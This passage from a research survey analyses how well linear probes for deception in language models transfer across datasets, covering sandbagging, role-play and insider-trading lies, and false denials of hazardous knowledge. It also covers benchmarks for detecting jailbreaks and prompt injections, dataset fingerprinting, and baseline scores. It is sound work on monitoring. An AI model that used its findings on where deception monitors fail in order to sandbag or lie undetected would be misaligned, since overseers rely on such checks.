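According to Natarajan and colleagues, the original probe sometimes fired on honest replies, and probes of this kind often flag harmless fiction and role-play. A probe with a 1% false alarm rate on ordinary chat could still often flag fiction and role-play, because ordinary chat may contain little of either.

### Complete matrices for five smaller models

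The scores for the 70B model measure how well probes trained on simple lies work in harder scenarios, but not how well probes trained on those scenarios work elsewhere. In August 2026, an independent researcher built complete three-by-three matrices for five smaller models (1 to 9 billion parameters), using the role-play, insider trading and sandbagging replies that the 70B model had written for the original study as the three datasets. Each probe used the average activations over a reply, at the same relative depth as in that study (27.5% of the way through the layers).

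The mean self score ranged from 0.88 to 0.91 across models. The 30 transfer scores averaged 0.468, and 11 of them were below 0.5. Of the scores the researcher highlighted, the lowest came from probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging. The last column shows the effect of multiplying every probe score by −1.

| Model | Role-play to sandbagging | With the sign flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 | 0.843 |
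| Gemma-2-2B | 0.186 | 0.814 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.205 | 0.795 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.221 | 0.779 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.273 | 0.727 |

The overall average of 0.468 is close to what guessing would give, but the five cells in the table average 0.21 and the other 25 average about 0.52.

The standard errors in these five cells are at most 0.016, so even the highest score, 0.273, is about 14 standard errors below chance. The role-play probes must respond to something that distinguishes honest from deceptive sandbagging replies, but with the opposite sign. Datasets A and D in the two-feature example are related in the same way. The reversal appears in two model families, so a quirk of one model is an unlikely cause. However, all five models processed the same text, and an artefact in that text could reverse all five rankings.

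Flipping the sign would help only someone who already knew the ranking was reversed, and finding that out takes labelled sandbagging examples. With such examples, training a new probe is better, since probes trained on sandbagging scored between 0.99 and 1.00. The flipped probe would also fail on role-play, where its self score for Llama-3.1-8B would fall from 0.94 to 0.06.

These two datasets don't always produce the reversal either. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports 0.606 for the same transfer in Llama-3.1-8B. Its probes read layer 15 of 32, while the reversed probe read roughly layer 9. Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes in the same model also reversed in early layers but not in middle ones. The choice of layer could therefore explain the difference, but the two deception experiments also kept different numbers of labelled examples.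 Comparing probes at both layers on the same examples would show whether the layer is responsible.

The matrices have other limits. They are one person's work, and the role-play dataset has only 84 honest dialogues. In an early check, the self score ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random split, so the researcher switched to five-fold cross-validation, in which every example serves once as test data. The researcher had also set a minimum of 0.94 for the role-play self score in Llama-3.1-8B but went ahead with a score of 0.9365.

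The small models also did not write the replies, and a model may represent another model's lie differently from its own. Kirch and colleagues studied how training on text the model did not write affects probes for eight behaviours. When the subject domain changed, deception probes lost more AUROC than probes for any of the other behaviours.

Format may also matter, since the sandbagging replies answer multiple-choice questions while the role-play replies are free-form dialogue. Even the 1B model's probe separated honest from deceptive replies almost perfectly in the sandbagging dataset, so that dataset may contain an easy cue that has little to do with deception.

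### Six perfect transfer scores

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports the opposite result. He collected honest and false answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to 12 questions each in geography, science and history. He trained a probe on each subject and tested it on the other two. All six transfer scores and the self scores were 1.000.

All the lies followed the same prompt template, which invited the model to play a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. Nyoma concedes that the probe may have learned this difference. The topics changed from dataset to dataset but the template did not, so a program that only searched for the template's opening words would also score 1.000 in every cell. The five-model study has the opposite problem, because its format changes along with the kind of deception.

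Nyoma later added a second way of eliciting lies, a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false. To compare models with different numbers of activation values, he described each activation by its cosine similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. Probes trained on one format and tested on the other averaged 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families, so part of the signal carries over between formats. However, both formats include a request to mislead someone, and the probe could be detecting that request.

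The prompts for lies were also longer. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with meaningless filler to equalise the lengths, transfer between Qwen and another small model, SmolLM2, stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. But the score of a probe trained on Qwen and tested on a third model, Phi-3, fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The padding had almost completely reversed the probe's ranking, although the same answers were still lies. Nyoma suspects that Phi-3 reacts unusually strongly to the filler, but leaves the question open.

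### One model family at four sizes

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports matrices for four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. One dataset contains answers to factual questions, given under instructions to answer honestly or falsely. Another contains lies told in character, and a third contains answers that contradict the model's estimated beliefs. All self scores were at least 0.98, but the transfer scores were much lower and far less regular.

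| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies → role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Instructed lies → contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play → instructed lies | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play → contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs → instructed lies | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
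| Contradicted beliefs → role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

How well a probe transfers between the same two datasets can depend on the model. Probes trained on instructed lies do worse than chance on contradicted beliefs in three of the models but score 0.753 in the 12B model. Each model wrote its own replies, so the text also differs between models.

Kumar concludes that kinds of deception become more separate as models grow. From the smallest model to the largest, the average transfer scores are 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.42, so the evidence for a trend comes almost entirely from the largest model.

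To test whether a poor choice of layer caused the failures, Kumar retrained the probes at the layer that worked best for the target dataset. Retraining did not help in either of the two larger models, and he attributes the failures to the geometry of the representations. But his summary of the test gives average transfer scores of 0.711 and 0.602 before retraining, while the corresponding cells in the matrices average 0.575 and 0.418. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the test is weak evidence. Also, the layer with the best self score does not necessarily transfer best, as Poulis and colleagues' results show.

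Failed lies provide more convincing evidence that the probe detects the instruction to lie, or an intention that follows from it, and evidently not whether the answer is false. In the dataset of instructed lies, between 29% and 41% of the replies labelled deceptive were failed lies, meaning that they still contained the correct answer. In the 4B model, the probe scored 0.998 when the deceptive examples were successful lies and 0.999 when they were failed ones. The 27B scores were 1.000 and 0.998. Kumar considers recognition of the instruction the more likely explanation, but he doesn't rule out intention.

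Changing the style of the replies also lowered the scores. When Kumar told the 27B model to answer in one of eight styles, such as pirate speech or slang, the average score fell to 0.485. He then added four of the styles to the training data and moved the probe from layer 27 to layer 34. The new probe scored 0.983 on the four styles it had not seen, which he presents as a recovery from near chance. But because of the change in layer, a probe trained at layer 34 without the extra styles already scored 0.921 on those four, so adding styles raised the score by only 0.06.

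### A different probe for each kind of deception

Natarajan and colleagues argue against expecting any single probe to work everywhere, because deception takes many forms. They wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, bluffing, concealment and white lies, and trained a probe on each pair. They tested the probes on replies from Gemma-2-9B in ten richer datasets.

| Probe | Mean AUROC on ten datasets |
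|---|---|
| Original honest and dishonest instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on validation examples | 0.721 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset, chosen after seeing the scores | 0.797 |

The gains varied widely. On a dataset where the model is under pressure to contradict facts it has learned, the score rose from 0.374 with the original instructions to 0.697 with instructions about giving a convenient but inaccurate answer. On sandbagging, the score rose from 0.518 to 0.657 with instructions about concealment.

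Picking the best of many probes after seeing the scores always produces some improvement. To check whether the choices were stable, Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe on half of each dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the matches are not just luck. But probes trained on the test datasets themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, and the matched probes are still far from that. Choosing the right kind of deception closes only about a third of the gap to those scores.

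The researchers also built a matrix with the 16 probes in rows and 16 artificial datasets in columns, one for each kind of deception. The matching probe ranked among the best three for eight of the 16 datasets, compared with three datasets expected by chance. Some datasets were easy for many of the probes, and the scores of six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, correlated at 0.84 or more. The probes therefore detect fewer than 16 separate things.

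This matrix favours the view that deception is heterogeneous, but it doesn't exclude prompt recognition. A probe trained on instructions to be evasive may recognise another such instruction with different wording. In another analysis, of 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes detect intent rather than content, but probes that merely classified instructions would produce a similar result. The choice of layer explained only 2.7%, but the comparison covered just layers 20, 25 and 31, so it doesn't show whether early layers would differ.

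Intent and content can differ, as in one example where the model was asked to speak for Boeing and protect its reputation but truthfully answered a question about faulty software. The original probe flagged this answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may flag honest answers as deceptive when the assigned role calls for a lie.

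### Denying dangerous knowledge

Reversed rankings also occur in large models. The benchmark Liars' Bench contains 72,863 lies and honest replies, according to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026). One of its tests asks models whether they know how to carry out a hazardous task, and a reply counts as a lie if the model denies knowledge it has shown elsewhere. The Liars' Bench paper reports an AUROC of 0.12 on this test for a probe of Llama 3.3 70B.

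*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found the same reversal in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The researchers trained probes on the benchmark's training examples together with fabricated answers from another collection. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.14 on the denials at a layer 20% of the way through the model and 0.13 at 66%. With the usual threshold, it caught 1% of the lies at the earlier layer and none at the later one. More complex probes did no better. A reference probe, trained on half of the denial dataset and tested on the other half, scored 0.94 and 0.95.

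Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler possible explanation is that the probe associates cautious refusals with honesty. Every lie in this dataset is a denial, so such a probe would rank the replies backwards. The reference probe's results can't rule out either explanation, because it could score highly by distinguishing denials from admissions. It also uses activations taken after a follow-up question about whether the last reply was deceptive, so its input differs from the ordinary probe's.

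Scores depended on the kind of lie in the training data. Training on omissions, in which a reply leaves out something important, gave the best score on the denials at both depths. This fits the idea that deception has several forms, since a false denial also withholds information. No kind of lie was best on all four test datasets, and a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not best on any. Moustafa and colleagues tested only two depths and did not test the differences for statistical significance, so the rankings may be unreliable.

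### Format, or several kinds of deception?

A probe trained on one deception dataset may fail on another for two main reasons. The probe may have learned a format that the datasets don't share, or the label "deceptive" may cover several properties that the model represents separately. The second reason is a case of label disagreement. For example, whether an actor's false line counts as deception depends on the definition. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses role-play to challenge eight earlier probes.

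The evidence that probes respond to format is more direct than the evidence that there are several kinds of deception. Padding reversed a ranking in Nyoma's experiment, and Kumar's probe scored failed lies as highly as successful ones. The evidence for several kinds of deception comes mostly from differences between probes whose instructions, topics or reply formats also differ.

Format can't explain all the results, because matching the kind of deception did improve some scores. Failed transfer also doesn't prove that the model has no common representation. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tests this by splitting the role-play activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which they vary most. Yoo and Skapars searched for a small set of components on which a probe trained only on role-play would transfer. With about 14 components,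 the sandbagging score rose from 0.606 to 0.832, close to that of a probe trained on sandbagging itself.

Role-play training data therefore contain directions that also work for sandbagging, but an ordinary probe doesn't give them enough weight. The search chose components using labelled sandbagging examples, so it can't be used to build a probe for an unknown dataset. When a language model chose components by reading examples from the role-play data alone, the score rose only to 0.662. The same method worked much better for reports that conceal insider trading, raising the score from 0.706 to 0.881. According to the language model, most of the components the ordinary probe relied on were surface patterns, such as an explicit "Yes" or "No".

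Varying format and kind of deception independently would separate the two readings better. Researchers could create four datasets by writing role-play lies and sandbagging replies both as free dialogue and as multiple-choice answers. If probes learn format, those trained on one multiple-choice dataset should transfer well to the other and badly to the dialogues. If the model represents the two kinds of deception separately, the high scores in the matrix should instead be between datasets that share a kind of deception.

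The honest and deceptive replies within each dataset should also follow the same prompt, so that the instruction can't reveal the label. *Telling FIBS* (2026) comes close to this. It takes questions that a model answers consistently in ten neutral attempts, adds a hint that favours a different answer, and samples replies until some follow the hint and others don't. A probe can't separate these replies by recognising the prompt, but it could still detect agreement with the hint. Adding cases where the hint favours the model's original answer, as Ying and colleagues did for sycophantic lies, would remove that cue.

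## Recognising the dataset and leaving one dataset out

Deception datasets often differ so much in format that a reader could guess which one an example came from. To measure how recognisable datasets are, researchers train a dataset-identity classifier to predict which of several datasets an example came from. The datasets do not need to share labels, because their names serve as the labels. High accuracy on new examples means that the datasets differ in some systematic way that another classifier could also use.

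### Name That Dataset

Torralba and Efros called this test "Name That Dataset". They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 photographs from each of 12 collections and tested it on 300 others from each. Their best classifier identified the right collection for 39% of the test photographs, compared with 8% by chance, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. It tended to confuse collections of whole scenes with each other, and collections of single objects with each other.

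The collections had different aims, so some of this result reflects differences in what they contain. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars, cropped from the photographs in five collections. The classifier was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. ImageNet had many racing cars, PASCAL showed cars from unusual angles, and small objects often hid part of the car in LabelMe.

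Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with much larger collections that were meant to be more varied. Their main test used YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned images from across the Internet) and DataComp (images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages). A neural network trained on a million images from each named the correct dataset for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% by chance. Twenty researchers, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

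Three further collections bring the total to six, which gives 20 possible combinations of three. Accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them. The other four are the only combinations that include both DataComp and LAION, which come from the same web archive.

A large network can memorise its training images, so Liu and He checked whether that explained the result. They divided YFCC at random into three pseudo-datasets with no real difference between them. With up to 1,000 images in each, the network learned the training labels perfectly but did no better than chance on new images. With 100,000 in each, it could not even learn the training labels. On the real collections, accuracy on new images rose as the number of training images increased. The network must therefore have found patterns common to the images in each collection.

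Liu and He also tried to remove low-level traces of how the images were processed. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 81% after they changed the colours, added noise or blurred the images, and fell to 68.4% when they reduced the images to 32 × 32 pixels. The features the network learned by naming datasets also helped somewhat in recognising objects. A linear classifier built on them correctly classified 27.7% of ImageNet's photographs, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights. Liu and He conclude that the network learns generalisable patterns with some semantic content, though they do not identify the patterns, and that a decade of larger collections has not solved dataset bias.

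### What gives the source away

Networks may recognise a dataset by the original size of its images. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) point out that typical image sizes differ between the datasets, and that resizing the images to fit a network leaves traces that blur and noise don't remove. They generated meaningless textures at 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and gave them to three networks trained to identify the dataset an image came from. The networks assigned between 75% and 83% of the textures to DataComp. When the textures were 640 × 640 pixels, a common size in CC, the networks assigned about half to CC.

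Saleknia and Sabokrou then shrank every real image to 112 × 112 pixels before enlarging it to the networks' usual 224 × 224. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. Resizing traces therefore seem to matter, but the networks still identified the correct source about twice as often as chance. The researchers also subtracted a shrunken and re-enlarged copy of each image from the original, and networks trained on the differences were right 88–89% of the time. These differences retain some image content, including edges and fine texture, although the researchers treat them as pure resizing artefacts.

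To measure content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou sorted the images into three groups by their features in DINOv2, a pretrained image model, without using the names of the collections. The groups matched the collections for only 47% of images, and they concluded that earlier work greatly overstated differences in content. I think this conclusion is too strong, because grouping picks out the largest divisions among the images, such as indoor and outdoor scenes, and collections can differ consistently in content without matching those divisions. A linear classifier trained on the same features identified the correct collection 67% of the time, although it could also use any resizing traces left in them. Differences in content and resizing both matter when looking for shortcuts, since a classifier can exploit an image's size as easily as its subject.

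Text datasets can also be recognised. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) studied datasets used to train language models. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb all come from Common Crawl and went through similar filtering, but a small language model identified which of the three a text came from 74.8% of the time (chance is 33.3%). On C4 and FineWeb alone, it was right about 87% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

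Removing line breaks, list markers and other formatting lowered the model's accuracy on this pair from 87.4% to 72.4%. A classifier that used only word counts reached 63.5%. When Mansour and Heckel had another language model rewrite every text with as little special formatting as possible, accuracy was still 66.0%. Rewriting two datasets in a common style can therefore weaken the cues to a text's source without removing them.

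The fingerprints also appear in text that language models write. Mansour and Heckel had three models, each trained on a different collection, generate text from a single starting token. A classifier trained on the original collections identified the right collection for 89.2% of the generated passages, almost the same accuracy as on the original text. Another classifier distinguished answers by Qwen-2.5-7B from answers by GPT-4o 97.4% of the time. If one model wrote the honest replies in a dataset and another wrote the lies, a probe could separate them without detecting deception.

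### When a recognisable source matters

Recognising the source is possible in many datasets where it would be useless as a shortcut. Zech and colleagues' network could name the hospital behind almost any X-ray, but this gave it no help with the diagnosis when pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals. What matters is how much the source reveals about the label. If dataset s supplies a share p_s of the pooled examples, and a share q_s of its examples are positive, then the best accuracy from the source alone is

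accuracy from source = Σ p_s · max(q_s, 1 − q_s)

A classifier that recognises only which dataset an example came from does best by predicting that dataset's more common label. With two datasets of equal size, its accuracy is 50% if each is half positive, and 80% if one is 80% positive and the other 20%. It reaches 100% if one dataset is all positive and the other all negative, as with the sources of many early COVID-19 datasets.

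This shortcut arises only if the training data come from more than one source. Each row of an ordinary transfer matrix uses training examples from a single dataset, so the dataset's identity can't help to separate the classes. The features that make a dataset recognisable can still worsen transfer scores. Mansour and Heckel trained a small language model on each of seven text collections and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On DCLM, one of the easiest collections to recognise, the model trained on it scored 32.3 and the other six scored between 45.4 and 57.2. DCLM often has blank lines between sentences, and some of the gap may come from the other models failing to predict them.

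### Eighteen datasets of prompts

Datasets with only one class are common in research on malicious prompts, where one team collects attacks and another collects ordinary requests. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 datasets from this field, with about 105,000 prompts in total. The attacks include requests for harmful information, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, in which an email or web page contains hidden instructions for the model. Fomin merged two of the password datasets for testing. Six of the resulting 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts, five contain only benign prompts, and six contain both.

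Given the dataset sizes and malicious shares that Fomin lists, the formula above implies that a classifier that perfectly recognised each prompt's dataset, but used no other information, would be right on about 90% of the pooled prompts. Ranking the prompts by the malicious share of their dataset would give an AUROC of about 0.97.

Fomin trained linear probes in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the probe trains on all the datasets except one and is tested on that one. Each dataset is the test set once, and a single AUROC is calculated from the scores on all of them.

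| Language model | Cross-validation | One dataset left out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Cross-validation gives nearly the same result for all four models, while leaving a dataset out separates them clearly. (The rounded scores for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points, slightly more than the reported gap.)

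Averages hide large differences between datasets. When the test dataset was left out of training, the Llama probe detected 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe for the smallest Qwen model detected none.

The single AUROC also combines scores from 17 different probes. Fomin found that the best decision threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, so some of the fall from 0.996 may reflect scores on different scales rather than poorer ranking within each dataset. AUROC can be calculated only within datasets that contain both classes, where it ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

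To test whether one-class datasets explain the gap, Fomin looked at five of the six mixed datasets. Accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when the test dataset was left out of training, so recognising one-class datasets can't be the whole explanation. Including the sixth, BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, raises the reported gap to 41.1 points. That figure doesn't fit the main results, where the probe classified 63.1% of BIPIA correctly. Even if the probe had been perfect on BIPIA in cross-validation, the weighted average gap would be only about 21 points.

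A loss on the mixed datasets can also come from label disagreement. Fomin lists political bias among the attack types in one of them and context manipulation in another, and the people who built these datasets may have defined "malicious" differently.

### Which features depend on one dataset

A classifier that predicts which dataset a prompt came from confirmed that the sources are easy to recognise. Using features from a sparse autoencoder, it picked the right one of 18 datasets for 96.6% of prompts, compared with about 6% by chance. Using the language model's raw activations, it was right for 89.1%. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites these activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once and each of which ideally stands for one recognisable idea.

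Fomin then asked which of these features a malicious-prompt probe uses only because of a particular dataset. Let w_j be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is left out. The coefficient-retention score is

r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe. Its weight is 1.9 without dataset A, 2.1 without B and 0.3 without C. The ratios to the full weight are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.15, so the feature's retention is 0.15. Fomin flags a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5, so this one is flagged as a shortcut that depends on C. A negative ratio means the weight changes sign when a dataset is removed.

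Among the 50 features with the largest weights, the score flags 14 (28%) for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. The Llama share falls to 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 flagged Llama features were at least 1.5 times as active on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so they would have looked useful in a simple comparison of the two classes.

Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut. If C were the only dataset with attempts to extract a password, a feature that detects them would lose its weight without C, even though it detects a real attack. Mosscap, a dataset of password attacks, accounts for more of the flagged features than any other dataset Fomin names. Its prompts also share one set of instructions about a secret password, so those features could be detecting the attack or the template. High retention doesn't rule out a shortcut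 either, because a cue shared by several datasets keeps its weight when any one of them is removed.

Removing the 14 flagged features from the Llama probe lowered the average AUROC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features apparently made up for them, so Fomin does not claim that the flagged shortcuts cause the gap.

### Seven corrections that did not close the gap

Fomin also tried seven ways of making the probes less dependent on individual datasets. The last one in the table used Gemma-3-27B, and the others used Llama-3.1-8B.

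| Correction | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalise features that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give examples from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, with a milder weighting | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Set the flagged features to zero | +0.7 |

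Deleting the 16 directions had large effects that partly cancelled out. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset of email attacks and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. Fomin takes this as evidence that the directions for recognising datasets partly overlap with those for recognising attacks.

Eleven of the benchmark's 17 datasets contain a single class, so even a perfect detector of malicious prompts would help identify a prompt's dataset, because an attack cannot come from an all-benign dataset. A correction that removes everything predictive of the dataset will therefore also remove some information about attacks. Adding benign prompts to each attack dataset, in the same format and from the same source, would reduce this problem.

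Gaps elsewhere can be smaller. *Host phenotype classification from human microbiome data* (2022) used gut bacteria to predict colorectal cancer in ten studies, and the average AUROC fell from 0.80 in cross-validation to 0.76 with one study left out. In *Meta-analysis of 22,710 human microbiome metagenomes defines an oral-to-gut microbial enrichment score* (2025), which covers 15 diseases, it fell from 0.78 to 0.72. Part of the reason may be that when studies include both patients and healthy people, knowing which study a sample came from reveals less about the diagnosis. The cross-validation scores were also lower to begin with, which left less room for a drop.

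### Pooled training or one dataset at a time

With n datasets, leave-one-dataset-out testing needs n classifiers, just as a full transfer matrix does, but it gives one transfer score for each test set instead of n − 1.

The four invented datasets from the two-feature example show how the results can differ. The last column below comes from a least-squares linear fit to equal amounts of data from the other three datasets.

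| Tested on | Its own classifier | Trained on each other dataset alone | Trained on the other three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | B 0.99, C 0.76, D 0.04 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.99 | A 0.99, C 0.76, D 0.04 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.76 | A 0.59, B 0.59, D 0.59 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.99 | A 0.04, B 0.04, C 0.76 | 0.10 |

The separate scores for test set C make transfer look worse than it is. A classifier trained on any one of the other datasets does poorly on C, but one trained on all three does almost as well as one trained on C itself. As before, the opposite length cues in A and D partly cancel. Developers normally train on all the available data, so the pooled score is usually the better guide to performance on a new source.

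Pooling hides a good source for test set D. The classifier trained on C alone scores 0.76, but the one trained on A, B and C together scores 0.10. For test set A, the pooled classifier scores 0.76, and only the separate scores show that the datasets conflict, since one of the three sources gives a reversed ranking and another does well by using length.

Liu and He found a milder case of training on a mixture working less well than training on one good source in it. They trained image models without labels on each of six collections and on an equal mixture of all six, with as many images in total as each single collection. On DataComp, the model trained on LAION alone had a loss of 1.787 (lower is better) and the model trained on the mixture had a loss of 1.822, even though the mixture included DataComp images.

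A pooled score also depends on whether the training data includes datasets closely related to the left-out one. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together instead of one at a time, accuracy on their harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Similarly, in the study of 15 diseases, the mean AUROC for diseases with several datasets was 0.76 when training included other datasets on the same disease and 0.69 when it did not.

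Duplicates are an extreme form of this problem. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them benign, had exact copies in another dataset. When one dataset is left out, the copies in the other datasets stay in the training data, so the leak remains, although he writes that leaving a dataset out eliminates it. Removing duplicates would probably lower the leave-one-dataset-out score and widen the gap, as he expects.

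A full matrix is not always possible. A classifier can't learn to separate two classes from a dataset that contains only one, so Fomin's 17 datasets would yield only six usable rows. Adding benign prompts to the all-malicious datasets would allow more rows, but the scores would depend on the choice of benign prompts, as scores for photographs did when researchers swapped the negative examples.

Where pairwise transfer and leave-one-dataset-out tests are both possible, one figure can show both. *Pooled analysis of 3,741 stool metagenomes from 18 cohorts* (2025) puts self scores on the diagonal, pairwise transfer scores around it and leave-one-dataset-out scores in extra rows at the bottom. Each column then shows how the pooled classifier and every single-source classifier did on the same test set. *Batch normalization followed by merging is powerful for phenotype prediction* (2023) compares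 pooled classifiers with the average of the single-source classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show how well the best source did. Pooled classifiers also usually have more training data, so separating the benefit of variety from the benefit of size requires a second version with the total amount of training data held constant.

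## Reference scores that help explain a cell

Each cell needs a lower and an upper reference score, because comparing classifiers within a column shows only which one does best on that test set. The lower score shows how well a much simpler program does. A score of 0.80 is impressive if a classifier using only word counts gets 0.50, but disappointing if that classifier gets 0.79. The upper score shows how much room for improvement remains. If the inputs contain too little information for any classifier to exceed 0.82, then 0.80 is close to the best possible result.

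### A floor for each transfer score

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg proposes a lower reference called the transfer floor. This is the score of a baseline that uses only surface features. The baseline is trained on the same source dataset as the probe and classifies the same test examples, also without further training. For statements, the features are counts of words, word pairs and runs of two to four characters. The baseline doesn't use a language model, so its only information about the world comes from the training statements. Garg tries four kinds of classifier, one linear and three more flexible, and keeps the one that does best on held-out examples from the source dataset.

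Garg computed floors for four transfers between Marks and Tegmark's truth datasets. The cells below are accuracies, and chance is 0.50.

| Trained on → tested on | Floor (95% interval) | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" → translations | 0.49 (0.44–0.55) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities → negated translations | 0.50 (0.45–0.55) | 0.96 | 0.99 |
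| Cities → negated cities | 0.35 (0.32–0.37) | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" → "smaller than" | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Wording alone is useless for both transfers to translations, while the probes are nearly perfect. The result on the negated translations is the stronger evidence because it rules out a probe that detects likely text. The transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations doesn't rule this out, and its floor near chance is expected because the two datasets share few words.

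A floor below chance means a cue from the source tends to predict the wrong label on the target. For example, a large first number makes a "larger than" statement more likely to be true and a "smaller than" statement more likely to be false. The baseline trained on "larger than" got every "smaller than" statement wrong, and the 13B probe did almost as badly. The probe may have learned much the same rule, although similar scores don't prove it.

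The floor for negated cities is low because that dataset repeats every plain city statement with "not" inserted and the label reversed, so a classifier that memorised the plain statements is wrong about their negated versions. Garg's selected classifier, which is flexible, scored 0.35, while the linear one scored 0.47. Neither had found a useful cue on held-out plain statements, so the choice between them was almost arbitrary, but it determines whether the 70B probe's score of 0.37 is close to the floor or well below it.

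Self scores should also be compared with a floor, the score a classifier can get from wording alone. This floor is 0.99 on Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" dataset and 0.97 on their "smaller than" dataset, so a nearly perfect self score on either is very little evidence that a probe detects anything beyond wording. The floors on their other datasets are between 0.45 and 0.65.

A floor also depends on which features the baseline is allowed to use. Othello-GPT is a small model trained on the moves of a board game in which placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. Garg tested probes that read whether each square is black, white or empty. A baseline that uses only the square's position and the move number is right 62% of the time. One that also uses who last played on each square and when, without calculating the flips, is right 80% of the time. A linear probe with 74% accuracy beats the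 first baseline but not the second. Garg therefore recommends choosing the baseline before looking at the probe scores, and reporting a series of baselines that use progressively more information when no single choice is obvious.

### Baselines that see part of the input

Some labels depend on a relation between two parts of an input, such as whether one sentence follows from another in the task McCoy and colleagues gave BERT. A partial-input baseline for this task is given only the second sentence, which should not be enough to determine the label. If the baseline is more accurate than always guessing the most common label, the second sentences contain a cue. Their writers may, for example, have used "nobody" or "never" mainly in sentences that contradict the first.

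To get a transfer floor, researchers would take a baseline that sees only the second sentence of each pair, train it on one inference dataset, and test it on another. A good score would show that the datasets share cues in the second sentence, so successful transfer by the full classifier would be weak evidence that it compares the sentences. A score at chance would not rule out shortcuts that use both sentences. For example, a classifier that counts shared words could wrongly conclude that "the doctor visited the lawyer" entails "the lawyer visited the doctor" because they contain the same words.

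*How High Is 0.6?* includes a partial-input baseline for conversations. Chen and colleagues had trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations by playing users with known attributes. The table compares the accuracy of the published probes with that of classifiers that see only words and characters.

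| Attribute | Published probe | Wording, full conversation | Wording, user's turns only | Wording, trained on GPT-3.5 and tested on Llama-2-Chat | Wording, trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | – | – |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

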